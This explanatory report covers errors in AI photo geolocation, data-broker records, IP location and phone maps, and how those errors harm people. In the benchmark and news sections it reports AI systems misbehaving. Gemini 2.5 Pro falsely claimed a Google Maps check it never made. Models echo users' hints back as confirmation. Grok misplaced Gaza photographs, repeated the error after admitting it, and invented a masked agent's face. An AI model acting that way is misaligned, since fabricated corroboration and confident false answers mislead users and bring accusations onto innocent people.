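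Postma and Ramalho work for Bellingcat, whose earlier tests show how uneven progress has been. In June 2025 the group ran 500 tests with 25 of its own holiday photographs, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round that August, in which Google's AI Mode won and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One picture showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, and only AI Mode named the town. Most of the older models had named the right country, but many chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France.

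The scoring in that round gave a model 0 out of 10 if it made no attempt, so admitting ignorance earned nothing. Other scoring rules can hide errors that matter to people on the ground. Researchers often use a formula modelled on GeoGuessr's, where d is the error in kilometres:

score = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492.7)

An answer 500 metres from the right spot scores 4,998, and one 5 km away scores 4,983. The difference is trivial in the game, but 5 km can separate one town from the next. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, which gives as much credit for cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres as for cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

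Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of picture. Grainge and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 61% accurate on social-media-style images, about 85% of which contained text. On generic street views, the same model placed only 11.6% within 100 km. Seeing a model recognise a shopping street therefore gives a user very little idea of how it will do on a country road.

### The long tail of large errors

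Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, tested a multi-step system on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs, leaving out famous landmarks and pictures that directly gave away their location. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, the system placed 25.7% of the photographs within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km. The median error was 9 km, but the mean was 521 km. The published percentages translate into these numbers of photographs:

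| Error | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 135 |
| 1 to 25 km | 172 |
| 25 to 200 km | 107 |
| 200 to 2,500 km | 84 |
| Over 2,500 km | 27 |

Half the errors were smaller than 9 km, however bad the other half were. The mean adds up every error before dividing by 525, so a few answers on the wrong continent raise it enormously. All 525 errors together come to about 273,500 km. Even if every answer in the first three rows had the largest error its row allows, those rows would contribute only

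135 × 1 + 172 × 25 + 107 × 200 ≈ 25,800 km.

The remaining 111 answers, about a fifth of the total, therefore account for more than 90% of the combined error.

For a user with one photograph, the large errors matter more than the median error. A circle around this system's answer would need a radius of somewhere between 25 and 200 km to contain the right place 68% of the time, as the circle on a phone map is meant to. It would need a radius of about 2,500 km to contain the right place 95% of the time. Yet the system reports coordinates, and in a published example they have four decimal places, which specify a location to within about 11 metres.

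Models with similar median errors can also differ widely in how often they place a photograph accurately. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had median errors of 384 and 385 km, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km of the correct location, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet 5.

Extra reasoning placed more pictures precisely but barely reduced the largest errors. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where each picture came from, it placed 7.6% within 1 km, and 13.7% of its answers were more than 2,500 km off. With their multi-step system, these shares were 17.0% and 13.0%. Adding web search to the simple question raised the share within 1 km to 11.0%, but also raised the share more than 2,500 km off to 16.6%. A better tool could therefore become more dangerous in one respect, because its frequent successes would encourage people to act on the answers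 that are still far off.

The researchers also built a defence that edits a photograph before its owner posts it. It picks a false location that suits the general scene, then changes small details to match, about three per picture on average. With these edits, the Gemini system's median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. This suggests that precise answers often depend on a few details, so misreading one could have a similar effect. But the false location is a real place, and someone who trusted the answer might look for the photographer among people who have no connection to the picture.

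### Right answers with unsound reasons

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written explanation can be trusted to reveal such errors. Three elite GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, wrote 800 explanations of how they would locate 500 street scenes. An AI judge then compared the models' explanations with the experts', lowering the score for any points the models added or left out.

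Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at naming countries, was right 91.2% of the time, while the three experts ranged from 90.0% to 97.3%. Its explanations scored only 43 out of 100, while the experts' explanations averaged 57 when the judge compared them with each other. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the correct city and country without the photograph and had it make up an explanation. These made-up explanations scored 18, and those from four small open-weight models that did see the photographs scored only 22 to 29.

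Some of the gap is probably harmless, because two people can locate the same road for different good reasons. That is why even the experts scored only 57. The judge's scores also had a correlation of just 0.69 with human graders' scores, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because it wrongly treated a roadside post as unique to Germany. In another case it correctly named Ukraine, but its answer included a claim that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location. The model had no access to Google Maps, but a user would naturally read the claim as corroboration.

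Talreja and colleagues observe that models often jump to a conclusion and then list details to justify it. An explanation produced this way is weak evidence that the location is right. It can still be useful because a person can check whether each detail is in the picture and whether it rules out other places.

### When a hint comes back as the answer

People who ask a chatbot about a photograph often say roughly where they were. *GeoContext* measured how such hints affect models' answers, using street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities and avoiding the most famous landmarks. The researchers gave five models a true but vague hint, naming a place between 0.5 and 6 km from the camera, and collected almost 22,000 answers with and without hints.

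The models repeated the hinted place in about a quarter of their answers. The rate ranged from 12.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 42.3% for the smaller of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The distance to the hinted place hardly affected the rate. Models repeated 27.4% of hints in the nearest band, 0.5 to 1.5 km, and 24.6% of those from 3 to 6 km. Whether people commonly use the place to give directions also made little difference. However, moving the hint from 0.5 km to 6 km away multiplied the typical error by 2.8.

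The models most often repeated the hint when the photograph contained few clues to its location. At 65 of the sites, they usually failed to get within 1 km without a hint. When given a hint up to 3 km from the true location, their median answer at those sites was exactly as far off as the hint. At the other 44 sites, where the photographs were more informative, a hint 3 to 6 km off led to a median error about a quarter the size of the hint's error.

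Hints often improved accuracy, especially for weaker models at the difficult sites. One model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did about 8 percentage points worse with a nearby hint when the picture was informative. The greater danger is that the user mistakes a repeated hint for confirmation. If a detective mentions the neighbourhood where they suspect a photograph was taken and the model gives the same one back, the answer may contain no new evidence.

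The answer format probably contributes to the errors. The main experiment gave the models no "unknown" option, so they almost always named a building. A model that can't recognise the scene but must name something may use the place name the user supplied. This is the researchers' interpretation, which they didn't test directly.

They tested two remedies. Warning the models that the user might be wrong raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points at the informative sites and made no measurable difference at the others. Requiring the models to give a structured list of visual evidence before answering didn't measurably improve accuracy at either kind of site.

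### Checking a claimed location

A company might use a model to check a claimed location, for example by asking a driver to photograph a drop-off. In a second experiment, *GeoContext* gave the same five models a photograph and a place name, and asked whether the camera had been within 150 metres of that place. The experiment used 90 of the sites and produced 6,270 answers. The models accepted 69.9% of the true claims and 37.7% of the false ones.

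The study reports how well the models separated true claims from false ones at each distance, using the same sensitivity measure that Howard and colleagues applied to people comparing faces. If H is the share of true claims accepted and F the share of false claims accepted, then

z(F) = z(H) − sensitivity.

For H = 69.9%, z(H) is about 0.52. When the named place was 150 to 300 metres from the camera, sensitivity was 0.33, so z(F) is about 0.19, which corresponds to accepting 58% of false claims. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for every distance.

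| Distance from the named place | Sensitivity | False claims accepted (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 300 m | 0.33 | 58% |
| 300 to 700 m | 0.65 | 45% |
| 700 m to 1.5 km | 0.87 | 36% |
| 1.5 to 3 km | 1.03 | 31% |
| 3 to 6 km | 1.20 | 25% |

These pooled figures combine models that differed widely. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted about 80% of false claims in the nearest band, and Claude Opus 5 accepted about 35%. At 3 to 6 km, Opus 5 accepted only about 2%, but its caution also led it to reject more than half of the true claims.

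The models were using the photographs, at least in part, and could usually tell continents apart, though not nearby streets. When the researchers swapped in a picture from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims, and none when the picture was plain grey.

The models' stated confidence did little to expose their mistakes. They gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 83.8% of the false acceptances. The figure was 100% for the smaller Qwen model and 9.8% for Opus 5, so a company could filter out errors by confidence with Opus 5 but not with the other four models.

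Wrongly rejecting a true claim can hurt people as well. Suppose, for illustration, that a delivery company checks 100 drivers, of whom 90 stopped at the right place and 10 stopped a street away. At the pooled rates, the check would reject 30% of the 90 correct photographs, which is 27, and 42% of the 10 incorrect ones, which is about 4. The share of flagged drivers who had done nothing wrong would be

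27 ÷ (27 + 4) ≈ 87%.

### From a location to a home

An accurate location still doesn't identify a household. The number of people living within a given radius is

residents = π × radius² × population density.

In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a radius of 1 km gives

π × 1² × 5,000 ≈ 15,700 people,

and a radius of 150 metres gives

π × 0.15² × 5,000 ≈ 350 people.

Only about a quarter of the photographs in the Shi test were placed within 1 km of their true location, so narrowing the search to 15,700 residents is a good result by current standards. A circle with a radius of 9 km, the median error, would contain about 1.3 million people if the population density stayed the same. Even the 150-metre circle contains 350 people, so picking one at random would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

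The photographer may not be one of those residents. A picture can show where somebody stood for a moment, such as outside a friend's flat or at a bus stop on the way to work. To identify that person's home, a user needs further evidence, such as a name or an address record, and each piece adds another chance of error.

A chatbot can obscure this gap by naming a building. *GeoContext* grew out of an error one of its researchers encountered while travelling. The researcher photographed a building and asked a model what it was, and the model named a more famous building a few hundred metres away. That answer would pass a test that counts errors under 1 km as correct, but anyone who acted on it would go to the wrong building.

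Luck can also make a model look more precise than it is. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had six models estimate where 1,697 Twitter users lived from the users' writing. At least one model came within 1 km for 135 of them. Anthropic judged 23 of those 135 to be mostly lucky guesses, in which a model had named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

### News photographs in the wrong country

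In August 2025 an AFP photographer took a picture of a severely underweight nine-year-old girl in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where the picture came from. Orsini and Mahieddine report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Grok answered that it showed a seven-year-old girl in Yemen in October 2018, and gave that other child's name. Many people shared the answer. Some accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

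Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake, then repeated it the next day when users asked again. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the girl in Yemen. Grok had already misidentified another AFP photograph of a starving child in Gaza as one taken in Yemen in 2016, and internet users accused *Libération*, the newspaper that had published it, of manipulation.

Grok made similar errors with photographs from the Associated Press (AP). DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza City that Grok placed in Iraq in 2014. Under a post by US senator Bernie Sanders, Grok misidentified a photograph of another Gaza family as one taken in a Yemeni hospital in 2016. Users then filled the replies with claims that the pictures had nothing to do with Gaza, dismissing the hunger they showed as part of an earlier war.

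Grok may have placed the Gaza photo in Iraq because the girl resembled someone in an earlier picture. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that a Reuters photographer took a picture in 2014 of a Yazidi girl of similar age and features, but the fact-checkers found no picture from that time that matched the one from Gaza. If Grok relied on such a resemblance, it made much the same mistake as a face search that returns a lookalike, but we can't see enough of how Grok works to be sure.

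Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist, told AFP that pinpointing a photograph's origin isn't a chatbot's proper role. Typically, he said, a chatbot might reply that the picture could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any other country with a famine. Such a reply would have been more honest than Grok's and given nobody grounds to accuse Caron. De Diesbach also said that people should never use chatbots to verify facts. That advice goes too far if it rules out using them to find leads, since current models often get close to the right place. But a lead needs checking against something other than another chatbot.

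For news photographs, the best check is often the original source. DW used a reverse image search to trace the picture of the girl to AP, whose records gave the photographer, date and place. Where no such record exists, fact-checkers can compare features of the picture with satellite maps. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, describes this method as part of their everyday work.

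In late February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Gemini and Grok reportedly told users it showed a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*. Some opposition accounts separately called the photograph AI-generated. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that later checks confirmed it was authentic, and argues that the denials left victims having to prove their grief was real.

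A week or so later, a video of a large fire in Glasgow circulated on X with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) found that Grok repeated the false location when users asked about the video, and labelled a genuine photograph of the fire as AI-generated. The caption may have acted like the hints in the *GeoContext* experiment, but the caption was false. In other tests, Full Fact found that Grok had also misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as one in Tel Aviv.

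None of these fact-checks, tests or incident records describes a wrongful arrest that resulted from an AI model's guess about where a photograph was taken. Such an arrest could go unrecorded, because an officer could use a chatbot's guess to decide where to look for a suspect and never mention it in the case file. The known victims are people whose suffering others denied, and people accused of lying about that suffering.

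## Wrong addresses from data brokers, internet addresses and phone signals

A wrong location for a news photograph can turn strangers against people far away, but a wrong home address can bring strangers or police to somebody's front door. Most of these address errors don't involve AI, because broker files, internet location databases and phone maps rely mainly on stored records, radio signals and statistics. Some of the worst cases happened before chatbots became common.

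### How software decides that two records match

A broker that finds the same name on a lease and a court record has to ask how many other people would also fit. Suppose that 1 adult in 100,000 has the name. Among roughly 260 million adults in the United States, that is 2,600 people. If the records also give the same birth year, and about 1 adult in 60 was born in that year,

2,600 ÷ 60 ≈ 43

people still fit both records.

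In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a general method for weighing such evidence. It needs two probabilities for each field, such as name or birth year. The chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person is called m, and it is below 1 because clerks make typing errors and people move house. The chance that the field agrees when the records describe different people is called u. The weights are

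if the field agrees: log(m/u)

if it disagrees: log((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong together. The values of m and u in this table are illustrative.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 0.95 | 1/100,000 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 1/60 | +5.8 | −4.3 |
| Town | 0.80 | 1/1,000 | +9.6 | −2.3 |

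Agreement on name and birth year gives a total of about 22.4. The starting odds that a random adult's record is the right one are about 1 in 260 million, or −28.0 on the same scale. Adding the two gives −5.6, or odds of about 1 to 48, so there is about a 2% chance that the records describe the same person. If the town agrees too, the sum rises to 4.0 and the chance to about 94%, but roughly one merger in 17 would still join two different people.

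Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs for deciding whether a pair of records describes the same person. Software links pairs that score above the higher cut-off and rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and a person reviews the rest. A company that skips this review to save money has to link or reject the doubtful pairs as if it were certain about them.

The method doesn't require AI, although some modern software uses machine learning to set the weights. It usually assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, but that assumption fails for families. A father and son with the same name often share a town and even a house, so adding the weights for name and town greatly overstates the evidence that their records describe one man.

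### Merged files and old addresses

When a broker wrongly merges two people's files, the combined file can accumulate more errors, because a new record has to match only one of the two people to be added. If either person moves, the new address enters the shared file with a recent date that makes it look reliable.

A different address does little to prevent a bad merger. Because people move, disagreement on the town subtracts only 2.3 points in the table, far less than agreement on the name adds. A broker that treated every change of address as a sign of a different person would split many correct files in two.

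An address can also go out of date without any mistake in the matching. If one person in ten moved each year, the chance that a five-year-old address was still current would be

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

That calculation gives everyone the same chance of moving. But some people move often and others hardly ever, so the share of old addresses that are still right would be somewhat higher. If an address is out of date, a debt collector or a violent ex-partner who trusts it will probably find a stranger living there.

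### How often background checks are wrong

Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart measured errors in criminal records, which brokers assemble in much the same way as addresses. They compared the official state records of 101 people in New Jersey with two private reports on each person. According to the University of Maryland, where Stewart teaches, one report came from a regulated company of the kind that employers and landlords use, and the other from an unregulated provider such as a people-search website.

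| | Regulated report | Unregulated report |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one charge that wasn't theirs | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one charge missing | 90% | 92% |

These percentages are shares of people, so they don't mean that half of all entries were wrong. Someone with a long record has more chances of an error than someone with a single charge. With only 101 people, the 60% could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and the gap between the two kinds of report may be due to chance. Still, the study gives no sign that the regulated report was more accurate.

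Stricter matching normally includes fewer strangers' records but misses more true ones. Both errors were common in New Jersey, so stricter matching alone wouldn't have fixed these reports. In a statement quoted by HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, Stewart blamed the errors partly on matching by names and birth dates instead of unique identifiers like fingerprints.

Even a matching name and full date of birth can belong to the wrong person. In a population of 260 million adults, a name held by 1 in 10,000 is shared by 26,000 people. If their birthdays are spread over 60 years, or about 21,900 dates, an average of 1.2 of them were born on each date. A background check on one of them would therefore turn up, on average, about one stranger with the same name and date of birth.

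Other errors come from the content of the records. The Appeal, which covers criminal justice, reports that background-check firms include expunged records and often don't say whether an arrest ended in a conviction. The New Jersey study treated the state's own records as correct, so, as Criminal Legal News points out, it could not count any errors in them.

The study's percentages can't be applied to home addresses, which change far more often than court records do. Address errors are also harder to measure, because the United States has no official register of where everyone lives that researchers could check brokers' files against.

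### Flagged as a possible terrorist

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. Staff told him he was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged him because his name resembled one on a Treasury Department list of people with whom American companies may not do business. His wife bought the car in her name only, as the Federalist Society recounts.

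TransUnion's product used simple text matching, not AI. It compared only first and last names and labelled the results "potential" matches, according to Midpage, a legal research service. In the earlier example, a single listed name would fit 2,600 American adults, at most one of whom could be the listed person. Comparing birth years would have ruled out about 59 in 60 of the others.

The word "potential" was accurate, but it didn't show a car dealer how unlikely the match was. A dealer who turned away a flagged customer risked losing one sale, while selling to someone who really was on the list could break the law. So an innocent person could be denied a loan because of even a very weak match.

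Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged. A jury awarded each of them nearly $1,000 plus more than $6,000 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total. An appeals court cut the total to $40 million, and the Supreme Court overturned that award in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The Court held that only 1,853 of the people had suffered a concrete harm, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of false alert in their files, but no business received it during the period at issue, according to JD Supra.

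There is a reasonable argument for this distinction, since an error that nobody reads can't lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that a letter linking someone to terrorists is plainly harmful to the person who opens it. In practice, someone who finds a false entry early may have no federal claim for damages until another business has received it.

### What US law requires of data brokers

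The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires consumer reporting agencies, such as credit bureaus and companies that screen tenants and job applicants, to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The duty concerns procedures, so an agency that makes a mistake despite reasonable care has not necessarily broken the law. People can dispute an entry, and the agency must then investigate.

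People-search sites generally tell customers that they aren't consumer reporting agencies and that nobody may use their profiles to choose tenants or employees. Criminal Legal News describes such companies as unregulated. They don't need the consent of the person searched for, and there is no common procedure for disputing errors. They also have a financial reason to show too much, because a customer who pays for a report may feel cheated by an empty page.

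The act mostly applies to decisions about credit, housing or work, so a person has more protection when a wrong address appears in a rental application than when an angry stranger has the same address.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees credit reporting, proposed to bring many more data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. California's Delete Act of 2023 set up a single website where residents can tell every registered broker to delete their records, and it required brokers to start processing those requests in August 2026. This helps people who don't want to be found, but it doesn't require brokers to make their remaining records accurate. A person harmed by a wrong address may also not know that a broker has linked their address to someone else.

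### The farm at the default point

Every device on the internet communicates through a numerical internet address, or IP address. Companies such as MaxMind sell databases that estimate where each address is located. The estimates can be wrong because internet providers reassign addresses, and not all providers then update the location records. Often the data are only good enough to identify the country.

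MaxMind needed a default point for internet addresses that it could place only somewhere in the United States. In 2002 the company took the centre of the country, in northern Kansas, and rounded the coordinates to whole numbers, according to The Daily Parker (2016), a blog that quotes the original report by the journalist Kashmir Hill. The rounding moved the point more than 200 km, into the front yard of a farmhouse.

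Boing Boing's *A farm in Kansas receives non-stop threats and harassment* (2016) reported that the database listed 600 million internet addresses there by 2016. Visitors accused the owner and her tenants of being identity thieves, spammers and fraudsters. Police, paramedics and private investigators came looking for suicidal teenagers and makers of pornographic films, according to Consumerist. Vigilantes published the tenants' names and address online. Someone left a broken toilet in the driveway, which Neatorama's *Internet Mapping Glitch Wreaks Havoc on Kansas Farm* (2016) describes as "a strange, indefinite threat". This went on for years before Hill phoned the residents and explained why.

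One house could attract so much trouble because so many addresses were mapped to it. If even one in a million of them led somebody to the farm in a given year, 600 people would turn up.

Showing an accurate error radius would have prevented most of this. A circle around the default point would need a radius of more than 2,000 km to cover the contiguous United States, and anyone who saw that circle would have had no reason to drive to the farm. But users who saw only a pair of coordinates could enter them in a map, zoom in until a house appeared and find its address. MaxMind had no evidence linking any of those 600 million connections to that house.

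MaxMind told Hill that it hadn't known about the problem, but a network engineer disputed this on NANOG (2016), a mailing list for North American network operators. He wrote that he could find dozens of emails in which colleagues and customers had complained to the company about its default results. He argued that customers paid for "a definitive answer, not an 'unknown'". If he was right, the default point was partly a commercial choice, since a database with many blank entries would have been harder to sell.

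The company moved the default point to the middle of a Kansas lake, but copies of the old database remained in use. The tenants sued in August 2016. Their lawyer said the sheriff's office had last visited about a month earlier, well after Hill's report, according to Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*. The two sides settled in September 2017.

A lake is a much better default than a house because nobody lives in it, but unlike "unknown", it can still be mistaken for a real location. In July 2025 an engineer on a mailing list run by RIPE (2025), a body that coordinates internet networks, asked why 11 measuring devices appeared to be in a lake near Wichita. Another member answered that it was probably the default location for addresses thought to be in the United States. This was nine years after the fix, and the only harm was some confusion.

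### The search of Ruby Johnson's home

Phone maps usually show an error radius, but people can ignore it. On 3 January 2022, someone stole a truck in Denver with six firearms, two drones, $4,000 in cash and an old iPhone inside. The owner checked Apple's Find My app, which appeared to place the phone at the home of Ruby Johnson, a 78-year-old grandmother who lived alone.

The screen showed a large blue circle that covered about six properties, according to the ACLU of Colorado's *Appellee Ruby Johnson's Answer Brief* (2024). The brief says that two officers nonetheless swore that the screenshot meant the phone was inside Johnson's house. If the phone was certainly in the circle and each property was equally likely, the chance that it was in hers was

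1 ÷ 6 ≈ 17%.

If the circle contained the phone only 68% of the time, the rate Google aims for with its own circles, the chance would fall to about 11%. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that the thief had thrown the phone into the street.

Colorado Politics (2025) reported that the owner had driven past the house and not seen the truck, though the garage was big enough to hide it. Police who went to look saw only Johnson and nothing suspicious. On 4 January, an armed SWAT team arrived in an armoured vehicle and used a loudspeaker to order her out. She came to the door in a robe and house shoes. Officers put her in a police car and searched the house, damaging it and some of her belongings. They found neither the truck nor the phone.

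In fairness to the officers, they had reason to hurry because six guns were missing. They also had doubts about relying on the app and consulted a prosecutor. A deputy district attorney and her supervisor approved the warrant application after making some changes, and a judge signed it, according to Colorado Lawyer's *Johnson v. Staab* (2025). But the approvals added no evidence about where the phone was. The ACLU of Colorado, whose lawyers represent Johnson, says the app was the only thing that connected her home to the theft.

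In March 2024 a jury awarded Johnson $3.76 million, including $1.25 million in punitive damages against each of the two officers. The Colorado Court of Appeals reversed the verdict in May 2025. It held that a false statement in a warrant application violates the state constitution only if the officer made it deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The trial judge hadn't told the jurors to disregard careless statements, so nobody could tell whether they had found carelessness or something worse. The state supreme court declined to hear the case, and the new trial was due to start on 30 November 2026.

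Under the appeals court's rule, the outcome may depend on what the officers understood about the blue circle. Johnson's lawyers say the officers knew nothing about the technology and didn't tell the judge so. A jury could see that as an honest mistake, or decide it was reckless to swear to what a map meant without knowing how to read it.

### Jorge Molina's phone and car

In Jorge Molina's case, as in Johnson's, police relied too heavily on location data, but they also had other evidence that seemed to support it well. A gunman in a white Honda killed Joseph Knight in Avondale, Arizona, on 14 March 2018. A week later, with no other leads, detectives asked Google for every device that had followed the car's route. Google returned four accounts, according to the Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*. Someone using Molina's account had searched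 for "shooting in Avondale" that night, and Molina owned a white Honda.

Avondale police told FOX 10 Phoenix that all this information together had given them probable cause (*Suspect released in Joe Knight murder case; Avondale PD investigation continues*). If one person in 50 owned such a car, the chance of finding one registered to Molina by coincidence would be only 2%, so the match would strongly confirm the phone data.

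But every clue could have come from Molina's stepfather, who was the relative using Molina's old phone and sometimes drove the Honda too. If he had driven the car that night with the phone in his pocket, the location data, the search and the car would all have pointed to Molina, who was at home, because the phone and the car were in Molina's name.

Detectives could have noticed this before the arrest. Almost two months earlier, they had obtained records showing that police had caught the stepfather driving the car without a licence. According to Molina's lawsuit, Google's data also often showed him in two places at once. On one date it showed him at a retirement community in Scottsdale while his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town. A contradiction like that shows that somebody else may have one of the devices, even if the coordinates are right.

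During the interrogation, police told Molina they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene. The next morning they learned of his alibi. An Uber had picked up a friend from his home at about 12:11 a.m., and the shooting took place two miles away at 12:12. By noon a detective had texted the prosecutor that Molina was "highly unlikely" to be the killer, according to the lawsuit. While he was still in jail, the police department sent dozens of news outlets a press release naming him as the suspect.

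Prosecutors never charged Molina. In March 2019 police in California arrested the stepfather in connection with Knight's murder and another killing. Molina sued Avondale for $1.5 million that December. He said he couldn't get job interviews because employers who searched for his name found the accusation.

The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that police carry out a search when they obtain even a few hours of this kind of location data, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports. The ruling gives people more privacy, but it wouldn't have protected Molina, because Avondale police had a warrant.

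### Address scores in immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called ELITE, made by the data company Palantir. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* describes a map of people whom ICE might deport, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their address. The score runs from 0 to 100, according to Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, which summarises 404 Media's reporting.

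According to the digital rights group EFF, some of the addresses come from Department of Health and Human Services data, including data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Patients give a clinic or an insurer an address so that letters reach them. That address may be a relative's home or a flat they left a year ago, which would matter little for that purpose.

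Showing a score is better than presenting every address as certain, as many people-search sites do. It is useful only if somebody has checked it against results. Suppose that a score of 80 really does mean an 80% chance that the person lives there, and that agents visit 200 addresses with that score. They should expect to find the wrong household at

200 × 0.2 = 40

of them. If the score is badly calibrated, the number could be far higher. ICE could measure this by recording what agents find at each door, but no public figures show how often addresses with a given score are right.

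The app also affects which neighbourhoods agents visit. In sworn testimony about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an ICE officer said that agents used it to find "target-rich" areas, according to Particle.news. A cluster of doubtful addresses can make an area look promising even if many of them are out of date. Agents who go there may then stop people who are not on the app's map.

It isn't publicly known whether the score involves AI. A simple formula could calculate it from the age of a record and the number of databases that list the same address. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir is also designing an "AI platform" called ImmigrationOS for the agency under a $30 million contract, but that doesn't show how ELITE rates an address. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

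### Why agents raid the wrong home

Officers can raid the wrong home even when their records have the right address. In 2017 an FBI team with a warrant for a house near Atlanta broke into a different one. The warrant had the correct address, but the agent in charge had followed a satellite navigation device to the wrong place. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court sent the raided family's lawsuit back to a lower court to reconsider.

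An Oklahoma City case from April 2025 fits the pattern of outdated information better. Federal agents searched the home of a mother and her daughters, all US citizens, who had moved in about two weeks earlier. By the mother's account, the warrant named former residents. The agents searched the address the court had authorized, but if they had checked the day before who lived there, they could have learned that the people they wanted had moved out.

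In January 2026 immigration agents in St. Paul, Minnesota, led a US citizen out of his home in his underwear in freezing weather, then released him. The Department of Homeland Security said the agents were looking for two convicted sex offenders who lived at the address. His family said neither man lived there. If the family is right, the agents may have had an old record, a wrongly merged file or a bad tip, and each would call for a different remedy.

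No public evidence connects ELITE to the Oklahoma City or St. Paul raids. To establish a link, an investigator would need to know which source supplied each address, how old the record was, and what score, if any, the agents saw before the raid.

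## Chatbots, altered images and online accusations

After a shocking crime, thousands of strangers may try to identify the culprit online within hours, and some now ask an AI tool for help. An image generator can produce a face that belongs to no one, which they then match to a real person. A chatbot can repeat a rumour, or give details about a different person with the same name, in the same tone it uses for established facts.

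### How software invents a face

A small or blurred picture has lost information, and many different faces could have produced it. Suppose a program shrinks a photograph by replacing each square of four pixels with one pixel of their average brightness. A square with the values 50, 150, 50 and 150 becomes a pixel of 100, and so does a square of four 100s. Software that enlarges the picture has only the 100 to work from, so it can't determine whether the original showed the edge of a scar or plain skin.

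To make a face 16 times as wide and 16 times as high, the software must turn each pixel into

16 × 16 = 256

new ones. It fills them with details that were common in its training pictures. The result looks sharp because the software learned from sharp photographs, but the lost details are still lost. AI tools of this kind infer what might be in a fuzzy picture, as Peters (2025) explained in The Verge, and one of them turned a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama into a white man.

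A mask hides more of the face than blur does, because the picture records almost nothing of the nose, mouth and chin. Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details". An enhanced picture may therefore be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

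A face search on such a picture returns the closest faces in the gallery, as it does for any image. A blurred photograph of the culprit usually still matches the culprit somewhat better than it matches strangers. If software has invented half the face, much of that advantage disappears, and the top result may well be someone who resembles the invented features. The user also loses a useful warning, because a blurred image looks unreliable.

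### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an ICE immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos. According to an AFP story on SpaceDaily, an X user posted a picture of a masked officer and told Grok to remove the mask, and Grok produced a realistic face. Lead Stories (2026) found one account that shared an unmasked picture and said Grok had made it, and another that presented such a face as the agent's and asked whether anyone had seen him.

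*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that several versions of the image circulated and that the man was smiling in some of them. A tool that had recovered a real face from the video would not have added a smile. Comparing several attempts can reveal that a face is invented, but matching results don't prove that it is real, because a generator can make the same wrong guess twice.

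By late that evening, the picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. By morning, strangers were attacking at least two men with that name, neither of whom was connected to the shooting.

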